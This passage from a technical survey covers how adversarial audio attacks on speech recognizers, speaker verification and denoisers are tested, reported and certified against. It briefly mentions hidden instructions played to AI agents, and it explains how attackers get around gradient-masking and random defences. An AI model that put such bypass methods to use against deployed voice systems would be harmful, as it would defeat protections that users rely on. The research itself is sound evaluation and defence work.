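Wang and colleagues varied the equipment more systematically for AdvSV 2.0, their 2025 dataset of attacks on speaker verification. They worked in a soundproof studio to keep out background noise, so the devices were the main source of variation.

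| | Liao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Transcribing speech | Verifying a speaker | Classifying everyday sounds |
| Place | One indoor setting | Soundproof studio | Busy street; parked car |
| Loudspeakers | Not specified | Three, costing $50 to $300 | One desktop model |
| Recorders | Smartphones | Three mobile devices | Studio microphone; iPhone |
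| Distance | Not stated | 0.3 m | 0.46 m |
| Clean comparison | Played and re-recorded | None reported after playback | Accuracy on files |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 33.5% for one attack on RawNet, a speaker-verification network that works directly on the waveform. The rate varies widely across the nine pairs of devices.

| Loudspeaker | iOS device ($900) | Android device ($750) | Android device ($310) |
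|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 39.2% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| $90 | 48.3% | 28.6% | 38.9% |
| $50 | 34.1% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

A team that owned only the $300 loudspeaker and the $750 phone would have reported a success rate of 21.6%, while a team with only the $90 loudspeaker and the iOS device would have reported 48.3%. Chance explains almost none of this difference, because the dataset's totals imply 5,669 recordings for each pair, which is enough to estimate each rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Price doesn't explain it either, because the cheapest loudspeaker had a slightly higher average success rate than the most expensive one.

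An attack on ECAPA, a network that uses features modelled on human hearing, succeeded in at least 99.9% of trials with each of the same nine pairs of devices. So testing with one pair can be enough when an attack easily defeats the system, but it can be badly misleading when the attack barely works.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* used fewer loudspeakers but much noisier surroundings. It compared a microphone that sound engineers use for accurate recording with the one built into an iPhone 16 Pro. From the iPhone recordings, Audio Flamingo 2 gave the attacker's chosen label to 18–19% of the generated sounds and 1.25–11.8% of the sounds with small perturbations. One of the two collections has only ten kinds of sound, so random guessing would give the chosen label about 10% of the time. For that collection, the researchers also generated sounds without the adversarial step and supplied them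 as files, and the model gave the chosen label to 5.6% of them. They did not play these sounds in the street, which would have shown how many of the hits there were accidental.

None of the three tests varied distance or angle. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), where hidden instructions are played to AI agents while a user is talking, success fell gradually as the loudspeaker moved away from the direction the microphone faced. When Schönherr and colleagues moved the loudspeaker under a table in a lecture room, the WER against the attacker's phrase rose from 40.0% to 71.3%. In a meeting room, the same change raised it only from 55.3% to 62.0%. In their tests between 1 and 6 metres, the WER generally rose with distance, but for attacks without a masking limit it fell again at the larger distances.

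Liu and colleagues tested GhostPrefix in an office, an apartment and a vehicle in three different states, and measured the background noise in each. Their average success rates of about 90% are more informative than a result from one room. But they chose these places by hand, so an average over them gives the rate for a typical user only if users divide their time among them in the same proportions as the tests.

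### Ten plays without a success

Suppose an attack fails in all ten of its plays. If the true success rate is p and the plays are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If an adversarial sound fails in all 10 over-the-air trials, the tester can say with 95% one-sided confidence only that its true success rate is at most 26%. At that rate, an attacker who played the sound every few minutes would probably succeed within an hour. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

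In Protopopov's experiment, five settings had no successes in ten plays, and a sixth had one. These results can't establish that any of the five is worse than the sixth.

The 26% limit applies only to that sound, played through that equipment in that room. An attack that always works in one room out of five and never works in the others has a 20% success rate across rooms, but a tester who uses a single room will see either ten successes or, four times out of five, ten failures. More plays in the same room would not help. If the tester chose ten rooms at random and played the sound once in each, ten failures would, by the same arithmetic, support the 26% limit for rooms in general.

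Repeated plays of the same few recordings are not independent trials. Two recordings produced nearly half of the successes in Ettenhofer and colleagues' best office test, so treating the 500 or so plays as independent would make the success rate look much more precise than it is. Resampling whole recordings, or whole rooms if the test used several, and recalculating the rate each time gives a better confidence interval.

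### Equal error rates can hide unequal harm

A precise rate based on WER can still miss what users care about. Besimple AI, a company that builds evaluation data, made a benchmark of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that must be exactly right, such as email addresses, account numbers and dollar amounts. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports December results for two widely used recognizers, Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet. Both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet preserved 78.81%.

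The recordings were not under attack, but the same gap could appear in a test of an attack. A perturbation that raises the WER from 10% to 20% might garble filler words or most of the account numbers. Testers could find out which by including account numbers and similar values in the speech they play and counting how many the system transcribes correctly, with and without the attack.

A language model decides whether each value is recoverable from the transcript, which adds a source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues show how an automatic judge can distort a comparison. If the judge accepts a share h of true successes and wrongly accepts a share w of failures, the expected rate is

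hα + w(1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because it undercounts on one system and overcounts on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If the judge in Voice Code Bench handles one recognizer's formatting better than the other's, part of the 8.5-point gap could come from the judge. The scoring code and the judge's weights are public, so anyone can check a sample by hand.

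### What a report must state

Readers can compare two over-the-air rates only if both reports state:

- **The success rule.** This includes any threshold, how the testers standardized spelling and punctuation, and how accurate an automatic judge is on each system.
- **The count.** Readers need the number of recordings, the number left out and why, the plays per recording, and whether one successful play was enough.
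- **The control results.** Clean speech should go through the same equipment, and so should random noise of equal norm if the attack adds a sound.
- **The recognizer.** The version and decoding settings matter, as does whether the attacker had access to it.
- **The sound levels at the microphone.** A volume setting or a limit on the file doesn't show how loud the speech, the attack and the background noise were when they arrived.
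- **The physical set-up.** The main items are the reverberation time, distance, angle, obstacles, loudspeakers, microphones and any processing on the device.
- **The spread.** Separate results for each room and pair of devices show how far the average depends on the choice of either.

Two fully reported studies may still have used different rooms, so ranking their attacks requires playing both in the same session, at the same levels and over the same speech. For most other differences, publishing the transcript of every play would help, because a reader could then recalculate one study's rate under the other's success rule and denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the original team kept very detailed records.

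## What passing noise tests and surviving attacks shows

Good results in noise and echoes don't show that a speech recognizer will withstand sound designed to defeat it, and a series of failed attacks doesn't show that no attack would work. People often draw these conclusions from robustness tests, and either may be true of a particular system, but both need further evidence.

### Why random noise rarely finds the worst case

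For a small perturbation δ, the model's loss changes by approximately

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N,

where g lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the N samples. At a fixed norm, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and it then equals ‖g‖‖δ‖. With white noise, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of ‖g‖‖δ‖/√N. Ten seconds of speech has 160,000 samples, so √N is 400. White noise therefore needs roughly 400 times the norm, or 52 dB more, to match the best chosen perturbation.

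Testing with more random noise doesn't solve this. A draw would have to fall 40 standard deviations from the mean to reach even a tenth of the largest possible effect, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

The approximation fails for loud noise, which also drowns out the speech. Still, the hundredfold gap that Olivier and Raj measured on the large Whisper model is of a similar order.

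### Do the same models do well in noise and under attack?

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest public test of this question. It applies 114 perturbations to audiobooks and TED talks, including street noise, room echoes, changes of pitch and speed, and poor audio quality. It also includes real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and accented speakers. Two attacks are computed for each recognizer, at signal-to-noise ratios from 40 to 10 dB. One makes a new perturbation for each recording, and the other uses the algorithm of Neekhara and colleagues to make a universal one.

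The basic score is the rise in WER over clean speech, in percentage points. For everything except the attacks, the benchmark divides this rise by an estimate of how badly the disturbance degrades the sound, so that errors on mildly disturbed speech count for more. The first column below therefore uses different units from the other two, so only its ranking of the models can be compared with theirs.

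| Recognizer | Ordinary disturbances (adjusted) | Universal attack | Per-recording attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Parakeet CTC | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
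| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

The three rankings of these nine models hardly agree. Wav2Vec 2.0 large, for example, came last in two of them and first in the other. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. It is −0.28 between ordinary disturbances and the per-recording attack, +0.28 between ordinary disturbances and the universal attack, and −0.48 between the two attacks. With so few models, none of these values differs reliably from zero.

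The detailed results make even that first place doubtful. On audiobooks, the per-recording attack raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0 large by 44.3 points and that of Whisper large by 43.6. On TED talks, the rises were 17.9 and 63.6 points, so Wav2Vec's lead comes entirely from the talks. Shah and colleagues note this pattern but don't explain it. This kind of network may be harder to disrupt on TED talks, or the attack's search may have been less effective there.

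The table shows a rise of only 2.7 points for Whisper base under the universal attack, which greatly understates the model's vulnerability to universal sounds. The benchmark plays its perturbation underneath the speech. For the same model, Raina and colleagues trained a segment that plays before the speech, and it made the model return empty transcripts for at least 97.8% of unseen audiobook recordings.

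Averaging over many conditions can mislead even without an attacker. On Spanish speech, Canary's average adjusted score for ordinary disturbances was 120.3, compared with 11.9 for Whisper large. Canary's average is high mostly because it scored 699.9 in one category, accented speech. Without that category, its average would be about 24. For someone who transcribes a single Spanish accent, the accented speech score is much more useful than the average.

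### An adversarial test that was easier than background noise

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. The models heard spoken reasoning questions with background conversation, environmental sounds, overlapping speakers, noise, poor audio quality or an adversarial perturbation, with 40 samples of each kind. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored the answers from 0 to 10, and people reviewed the scores.

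The rankings agree somewhat better here. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation between the adversarial and noise scores is 0.44. Google's three Gemini models took the top three places for noise and three of the top five for the adversarial samples.

The agreement may reflect the attack more than the models. The attack could change each sample by at most eight steps of the 16-bit scale, about one eightieth of the 0.02 limit in several attacks on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Li and colleagues don't name the model on which they computed the perturbations, and they gave every model the same recordings. So for the closed models, at least, they tested whether a very faint perturbation transfers from another system.

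The adversarial perturbation seems to have done little harm. Li and colleagues give word error rates for nine models under five of the conditions, and seven models made the fewest errors on the adversarial recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's word error rate was 0.3% on those recordings and 10.5% on recordings with environmental sounds. The paper lists no error rates for the clean recordings, so it is unclear whether the perturbation caused any of the errors. The judges' scores add to the uncertainty, since GPT-4o gave the model OpenS2S 8.25 for adversarial robustness and Qwen3 gave it 3.83.

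A high score for "adversarial robustness" on this benchmark therefore says very little about an attacker who targets the model itself.

### Recognizers that know the test

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model handles even ordinary noise. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* examines 11 open recognizers on VoxPopuli, a public collection of speeches from the European Parliament. The dataset's reference transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, they often omit the audible "thank you" in "Thank you, Mr President", so a recognizer that writes down what was said loses points.

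The researchers used agreement among several recognizers to find 1,113 such mistakes in 745 clips. The six recognizers with the lowest WER on the benchmark, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes. The other five, all at 6.5% or above, reproduced at most 10%. When the researchers silenced a spoken number, Cohere's recognizer still wrote the right number in 18.5% of VoxPopuli clips, but in 7.4% of clips from parliamentary sessions recorded after its training. Some models evidently detect the benchmark from the voices and sound of the recordings and adjust their transcripts to suit it.

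This matters for noise tests because many of them add noise to well-known public recordings. With noise at 10 dB, Cohere's model still reproduced 29% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts, while Canary-Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 3%. The flagged mistakes affect about 3% of the reference words, so this drop would raise Canary-Qwen's WER by roughly 0.6 points. On a noise benchmark, that increase would look like fragility, although the model had become more faithful to the audio. Cohere's model would look more robust because it kept reproducing the mistakes.

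An effect of this size can reorder the leading models, which are less than half a point apart, but it is too small to explain the rises of 30 to 90 points under the per-recording attack in Speech Robust Bench. New recordings that no developer has seen would remove most of the problem. In the same study, appending eight seconds of unrelated conversation to a clip often stopped the behaviour.

### Noise removers that fail on noise

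Speech denoisers are the hardest test of the idea that systems that perform well in noise also resist attack, because developers train them solely to handle noise. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four open models: Demucs, FullSubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet. Their program spent about an hour on each clip, searching for a perturbation below the masking threshold that would make the denoiser's output as unintelligible as possible. They measured the results with STOI, a formula that estimates a recording's intelligibility by comparing it with the clean original.

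Without an attack, the denoisers raised STOI by about 0.04 on average. Under attack, the output scored lower than the noisy input by 1.25 for MP-SENet, 1.08 for Demucs, 0.99 for FRCRN and 0.49 for FullSubNet+. These are very large drops on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack worked both in heavy background noise and in almost clean speech, where only the voice could mask the adversarial perturbation.

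The listening test confirmed the effect on the three weakest models. Fifteen audio researchers understood the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising, but almost nothing afterwards. The share of words they transcribed correctly fell by at least 46 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The same listeners could hardly tell the attacked recordings from the originals, so the software didn't fail because loud noise overwhelmed it.

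The universal perturbations in Schwarzer and colleagues' study did only minor damage, so an attacker targeting live speech would need to know what the person was about to say. The researchers also simulated the room instead of playing anything aloud. Their program had the exact impulse response and applied it to the speech, the background noise and the perturbation. Three of the four models failed in this simulation too, but real equipment would add distortion, automatic volume control and compression, any of which might weaken the attack.

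Adding white noise to the attacked recording before denoising restored some intelligibility, but only at noise levels that also hurt the denoiser's normal performance. Schwarzer and colleagues note that the attacks were not designed to overcome this defence, and expect that an attacker who knew about it could do better.

FullSubNet+ seems to be the exception, since it lost less than half as much intelligibility as the others. Its size and general design don't explain this. During the attack, its gradients often grew to a norm of 10³⁰ or more, and the calculation became unstable. The attack may have failed because it could no longer compute a useful direction in which to change the audio.

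### When an attack has no slope to follow

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the model's loss to find changes to the input that increase the loss. A defence can stop these attacks by making the loss nearly flat immediately around the input, even if a slightly larger change would still raise it sharply.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every sample of a 16-bit recording to the nearest multiple of 256 before transcription. Samples of 1,000 and 1,010 both become 1,024. Small changes have no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero and the attack program stops. But the system is no safer against larger changes. Raising the sample from 1,000 to 1,160 changes the rounded value from 1,024 to 1,280, so the recognizer receives a different input.

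The attacker can get around this by using the real rounding to compute the transcript and pretending, when computing derivatives, that the rounding wasn't there. The pretence is fairly accurate, because rounding never moves a sample by more than 128 steps out of a possible 32,768. With q for the defence's transformation, the attacker now looks for the δ within the budget B that maximizes

loss(f(q(x + δ)), correct transcript).

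An attack that ignores the defence leaves out q. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses an objective of this kind. It explains that rounding and speech compression block derivatives, and that random transformations make them unreliable.

If a defence is random, the attacker can average the derivatives over many random draws, just as an over-the-air attack averages over many rooms. Attacks that use only the system's outputs don't need derivatives. Chen and colleagues point out that such an attack only has to send its queries through the deployed defence to become adaptive.

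In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of these defences had already been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks, so a designer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that others will fail too.

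The same thing has happened with audio. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested rounding and other simple transformations against existing attacks, including 25 recordings from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. The transformations offered some protection, but the team then designed an adaptive attack that could still produce working adversarial audio.

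Some transformations are harder to defeat. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used transformations to detect attacks and tested them against an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence. Plain compression and filtering did worst. Transformations that rebuild the audio from a description based on human hearing held up better, and some withstood the adaptive attack. Withstanding an adaptive attack is much better evidence of robustness than withstanding old attacks, although this result comes from the team that designed the defence.

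Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list signs that an attack failed because its search was poor. One is that an attack with less access does better than one with more. For example, Xie and colleagues' live attack often beat one that had the whole recording, and Reif and colleagues' noise bursts harmed Whisper more when evolved on Wav2Vec 2.0 than on Whisper itself.

Another sign is that the attack's success rate stops rising when the tester allows larger perturbations. With no limit on size, an attacker could replace the speech altogether, so any white-box attack that still fails must have a faulty search. A different sign appears in FullSubNet+, whose derivatives are too large to use. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that black-box attacks might do better against it, but they didn't try one, so its actual robustness is unknown.

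### Attacks computed on another recognizer

Vendors who keep their weights secret often rely on the fact that a perturbation computed on a different recognizer may not work on theirs. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that perturbations computed from gradients almost never transferred between recognizers. Targeted attacks are the hardest to transfer, because the second recognizer has to output the same sentence as the first, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

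In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), the same group changed one stage of a recognizer at a time and identified six factors that affect targeted transfer, including the recurrent network, the vocabulary size and the output length. Transfer was already well known in image classifiers, which have a much simpler output.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that similarity between the models matters most. It argues that the earlier attacks may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that a perturbation robust to small changes is more likely to work on other models. CommanderSong supports this view. Its optimization included random noise, and its attacks on the Kaldi recognizer also worked on iFlytek's.

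*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that targeted attacks do transfer to recognizers that use self-supervised learning. These models, which include Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM, first learn from speech without transcripts, and developers then train them to transcribe. Experiments that varied one factor at a time identified self-supervised learning as the main cause. However, Wav2Vec and HuBERT did best against the per-recording attack in Speech Robust Bench, so a model can do relatively well against one kind of attacker and be unusually vulnerable to another.

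The 2026 results extend untargeted transfer. Liao and colleagues' attack on the small Whisper model also disrupted the large one, and Sun and colleagues garbled most transcripts on three commercial services. Neither result shows that an attacker can make an unknown recognizer output a chosen sentence. Sun and colleagues also made three unfamiliar speaker-recognition models identify the speaker as a chosen person, but their perturbation was louder than the speech.

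The loudness of the perturbations may explain much of the disagreement about whether they transfer between models. When Schwarzer and colleagues applied perturbations made for one denoiser to the other three, STOI still rose by 0.03 to 0.08, about as much as without an attack. Even perturbations computed on two versions of Demucs had only a minor effect on a third version. An earlier study found that audible perturbations do transfer between denoisers. A larger perturbation budget lets the attacker use changes that disturb many models, while a strict masking limit may restrict the attacker to exploiting weaknesses specific to one model.

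Poor transfer is therefore an obstacle to a faint, targeted attack on an unfamiliar design, but it gives less protection to a product built on a public encoder. Ziv and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen command with access only to its encoder, so keeping the language model secret wouldn't have prevented the attack.

### What a failed attack is worth

Failed attacks are some evidence that a system is safe. Few attackers are research teams with full access and unlimited time. If competent people with better tools than the likely attacker try hard and fail, the system is probably safe from that attacker for now.

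A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose an attack finds a weakness within the attacker's means with probability s if one exists, and always fails if none does. A failed attack then multiplies the odds of a weakness by 1 − s. Starting from even odds, a failed attack with s = 0.9 lowers the probability of a weakness to 9%, while one with s = 0.1 lowers it only to 47%.

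Nobody knows s exactly, but testers can raise it and check it. They should build the defence into the attack, as in the objective with q, and also run an attack that needs no derivatives. They should loosen the budget until the attack succeeds, which shows that the search works on this system. Running the attack on the same recognizer without the defence is also useful, but it can't show whether the defence has hidden the gradients. Testers can also run the search for longer and check whether the loss is still rising when it stops.

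If ten attacks all followed the same useless gradient, their failures aren't independent evidence that a defence is robust. A gradient-free attack by a second team would add more evidence than nine variations on the first attack. Publishing the code and weights lets people with no stake in the defence try to break it, and a defence that survives several years of such attempts deserves more confidence than a new one.

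The claim should also state what access and resources the attacker had. Reif and colleagues' black-box search needed about 30,000 transcriptions, and a service that limits queries could make that slow or conspicuous. Schwarzer and colleagues' attack needed an hour of computing for every clip, so it can't be improvised against live speech. Raina and colleagues' segments silenced no recordings when moved to another size of Whisper, so an attacker who can't obtain the right weights can't use that method. A company worried about pranks may reasonably rely on these practical protections.

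Universal perturbations weaken this argument because an attacker has to develop the sound only once. A skilled team can spend months on one sound for a widely used recognizer and post it online, and then anyone with a phone can play it. A test meant to rule out universal attacks therefore has to match the skill and resources of the most capable person who might publish such a sound, even if everyone likely to play it is an amateur.

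## What a certificate guarantees

A recognizer that withstands every attack tried on it may still fail against a new one. A certificate rules out that possibility for every perturbation up to a stated size. Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can put a limit on how bad the worst case is, even though random noise is a poor tool for finding that case.

### The smoothing theorem

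Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the theorem that most later work uses. Let f be any classifier, such as a network that sorts one-second recordings into 35 command words. Smoothing turns it into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the answer c for which P[f(x + ε) = c] is largest.

Here ε is white noise, in which every sample is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the answer A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is above one half. Then

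g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. A bare majority therefore certifies a radius close to zero, while 97.7% agreement certifies a radius of about twice the noise level.

The full theorem also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the second most common answer, which gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q to 1 − p gives the simpler formula, which Cohen and colleagues' program computes.

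The theorem holds for any f. Other certification methods trace the effect of a perturbation through every layer. In 2019, none could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With smoothing, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The same smoothed model classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly.

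The guarantee applies only to g, so it doesn't protect a product that runs f once on each recording. As Park and colleagues stress, it also covers only changes in the space where the noise is added. For the certified dialogue model, that space was an internal representation of the sound.

### Why overlapping noise gives a proof

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x. If an attacker adds δ, the noisy copies form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap so much that most points could plausibly have come from either. So if f returns A for almost all of the first cloud, it must also return A for much of the second.

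The proof makes this exact by finding the worst case. The only assumption is that f returns something other than A on at most a share 1 − p of the first cloud. These errors do the most harm where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the ratio of the second density to the first depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. So in the worst case f returns A up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ and another answer everywhere beyond it.

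That leaves a problem in one dimension. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ. For the first cloud to have a share p of its points on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Adding δ moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, which leaves a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

on the near side. This share falls to one half when the centre reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p), and that distance is the certified radius.

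If p is 0.89, for example, the boundary is 1.23σ away. After a perturbation of 0.5σ, at least 77% of the noisy copies still get the answer A. A perturbation of 1.3σ is larger than the distance to the boundary, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, some classifier fits the same probabilities and changes its majority answer at x + δ. For a real network, though, the true safe distance may be much greater than R, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists. If f gives wrong answers only in a thin band centered on x, and 49% of the noisy copies land in that band, the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.025σ. But moving x in any direction never increases the share of copies that land in the band, so the majority answer never changes.

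### A ceiling set by counting

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run f on a much larger number, n, of fresh copies, and count how many get the answer A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from that count. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

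The bound can be too high by chance, with probability at most α, the failure level, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001.

Estimating the probability from a finite number of copies limits the radius. The lower bound is highest when all n copies get the same answer. If the true probability were p, that would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). For 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is 3.2.

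| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A classifier that answers "stop" to every sound is perfectly stable, but 10,000 noisy copies certify it only to a radius of 3.2σ. Using ten times as many copies adds a little over half a σ. This limit also explains why published curves of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop straight to zero. The drop occurs at the largest radius that the number of copies can certify, regardless of the network.

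A defender who wants a larger radius has to raise σ, and the network then has to recognize speech in louder noise. The longer the recording, the smaller the radius is relative to that noise. White noise over N samples has a norm of about σ√N, which is 400σ for ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second. Even with 100,000 copies, the radius can't exceed 3.81σ, about one hundredth of the noise's norm. If a recognizer tolerates white noise at an SNR of 10 dB, smoothing with that noise can therefore certify it only against perturbations at an SNR of about 50 dB or higher.

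Certifying also takes far more computing than answering, and each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds to certify. To answer, a deployed system would use fewer copies, perhaps 100, and abstain when the vote is close. In tests on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 12% led to an abstention with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to make the system abstain, which can happen even inside the certified radius. Near the edge of that radius, the guaranteed majority shrinks to little more than half, so a vote of 100 copies will often be too close to produce an answer. An abstention would be enough for an attacker who only wants a voice assistant to stop working. A defender can allow for this by certifying a larger majority. By the formula above, the share of copies with the answer A stays above 60% up to a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.25), which is only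 a quarter of σ smaller than the radius for a bare majority.

### A hundred copies, a hundred transcripts

All of this assumes that the noisy copies agree on an answer. They often do when the system chooses among 35 command words, but a sentence has an enormous number of possible transcripts, and noise can change individual words or letters. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models and noise at an SNR of 15 dB. No transcript comes near a majority, so p is far below one half and the theorem provides no guarantee.

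Olivier and Raj therefore voted word by word, using ROVER, a program designed to combine the outputs of different recognizers. It lines up the transcripts by the time at which each word occurs and picks the most frequent word at each position. Suppose three transcripts read "turn off the light", "burn off the light" and "turn off the lights". As whole sentences they tie at one vote each, but the word-by-word vote returns "turn off the light". ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and using more than 50 was impractical, so they mostly used 16.

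The noise itself makes transcription less accurate. On clean audiobook recordings, the WER of DeepSpeech2 rose from 9.7% to 27% with σ at 0.01 and to 63% with σ at 0.02. A majority vote over whole sentences from 100 copies didn't help (27% and 69%), but word-by-word voting alone lowered the WER to 20% and 50%. Combined with one further round of training on noisy speech, the word-by-word vote lowered it to 9% and 12%, so a retrained recognizer loses little accuracy at the smaller amount of noise. Without retraining, Olivier and Raj filtered steady noise out of the audio before transcription, which gave a WER of 14% and 26%. A newer Transformer recognizer defended in the same way went from 5.7% without noise to 8.1% and 15%.

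One passage of the paper gives σ as 0.1 and 0.2, but its tables give 0.01 and 0.02. The smaller values must be right, because the paper reports noise 7 to 14 dB below the speech. If σ were 0.1, speech that much louder than the noise would be close to the loudest level a file can store. Any certified radius is proportional to σ, so using the larger values would make it ten times too large.

Olivier and Raj then attacked the defended models with full knowledge of the defence. Their program averaged derivatives over 16 draws of the noise and ignored the noise filter when computing them. The first four columns of figures below show the WER on 100 utterances, capped at 100%, without an attack and under an untargeted attack at three perturbation sizes. The last column shows the SNR at which a targeted attack, with no limit on loudness, produced most of the attacker's chosen sentence. A lower SNR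 means the attacker needed a larger perturbation.

| DeepSpeech2 | No attack | 35 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB | Targeted attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Retrained, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 14 dB |
| Retrained, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |
| Noise filter, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 60% | 92% | 10 dB |
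| Noise filter, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 83% | 5 dB |

The defence works best against targeted attacks. Going from 27 to 8 dB makes the perturbation about nine times larger, which people would certainly hear. The abstract describes the strongest defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise, but the untargeted results don't support that. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear when the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB, and at 25 dB the untargeted attack still made the defended models get more than half the words wrong.

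Voting also added little robustness. With σ at 0.01, the retrained model had a WER of 30% at 35 dB and 57% at 25 dB when it transcribed a single noisy copy, practically the same as with the vote. Without noise at transcription time, the same model's WER was 50% and 82%. So the protection came from combining retraining with added noise, and the vote mainly reduced ordinary errors.

### Did Olivier and Raj certify anything?

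They proved a theorem but reported no certified radius for any recording. The proof handles the hundred different transcripts by reducing each one to a yes-or-no answer. For a reference sentence s and a tolerance k, the answer is yes if a noisy copy's transcript has a WER below k relative to s. This is a two-class classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies directly. If the answer for a noisy copy of x is yes with probability at least p, then for every ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ also give transcripts within k of s.

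This is weaker than a guarantee that the transcript stays the same. With k at 20%, a certificate for a ten-word command would allow one wrong word, such as "on" in place of "off". The reference s is the recognizer's own output, so it may already contain mistakes. The theorem also concerns individual noisy transcripts, while the system returns the result of a vote on 16 of them. If just over half of those transcripts are close to s and the others are nonsense, the proof does not rule out some of the nonsense winning a position in the vote.

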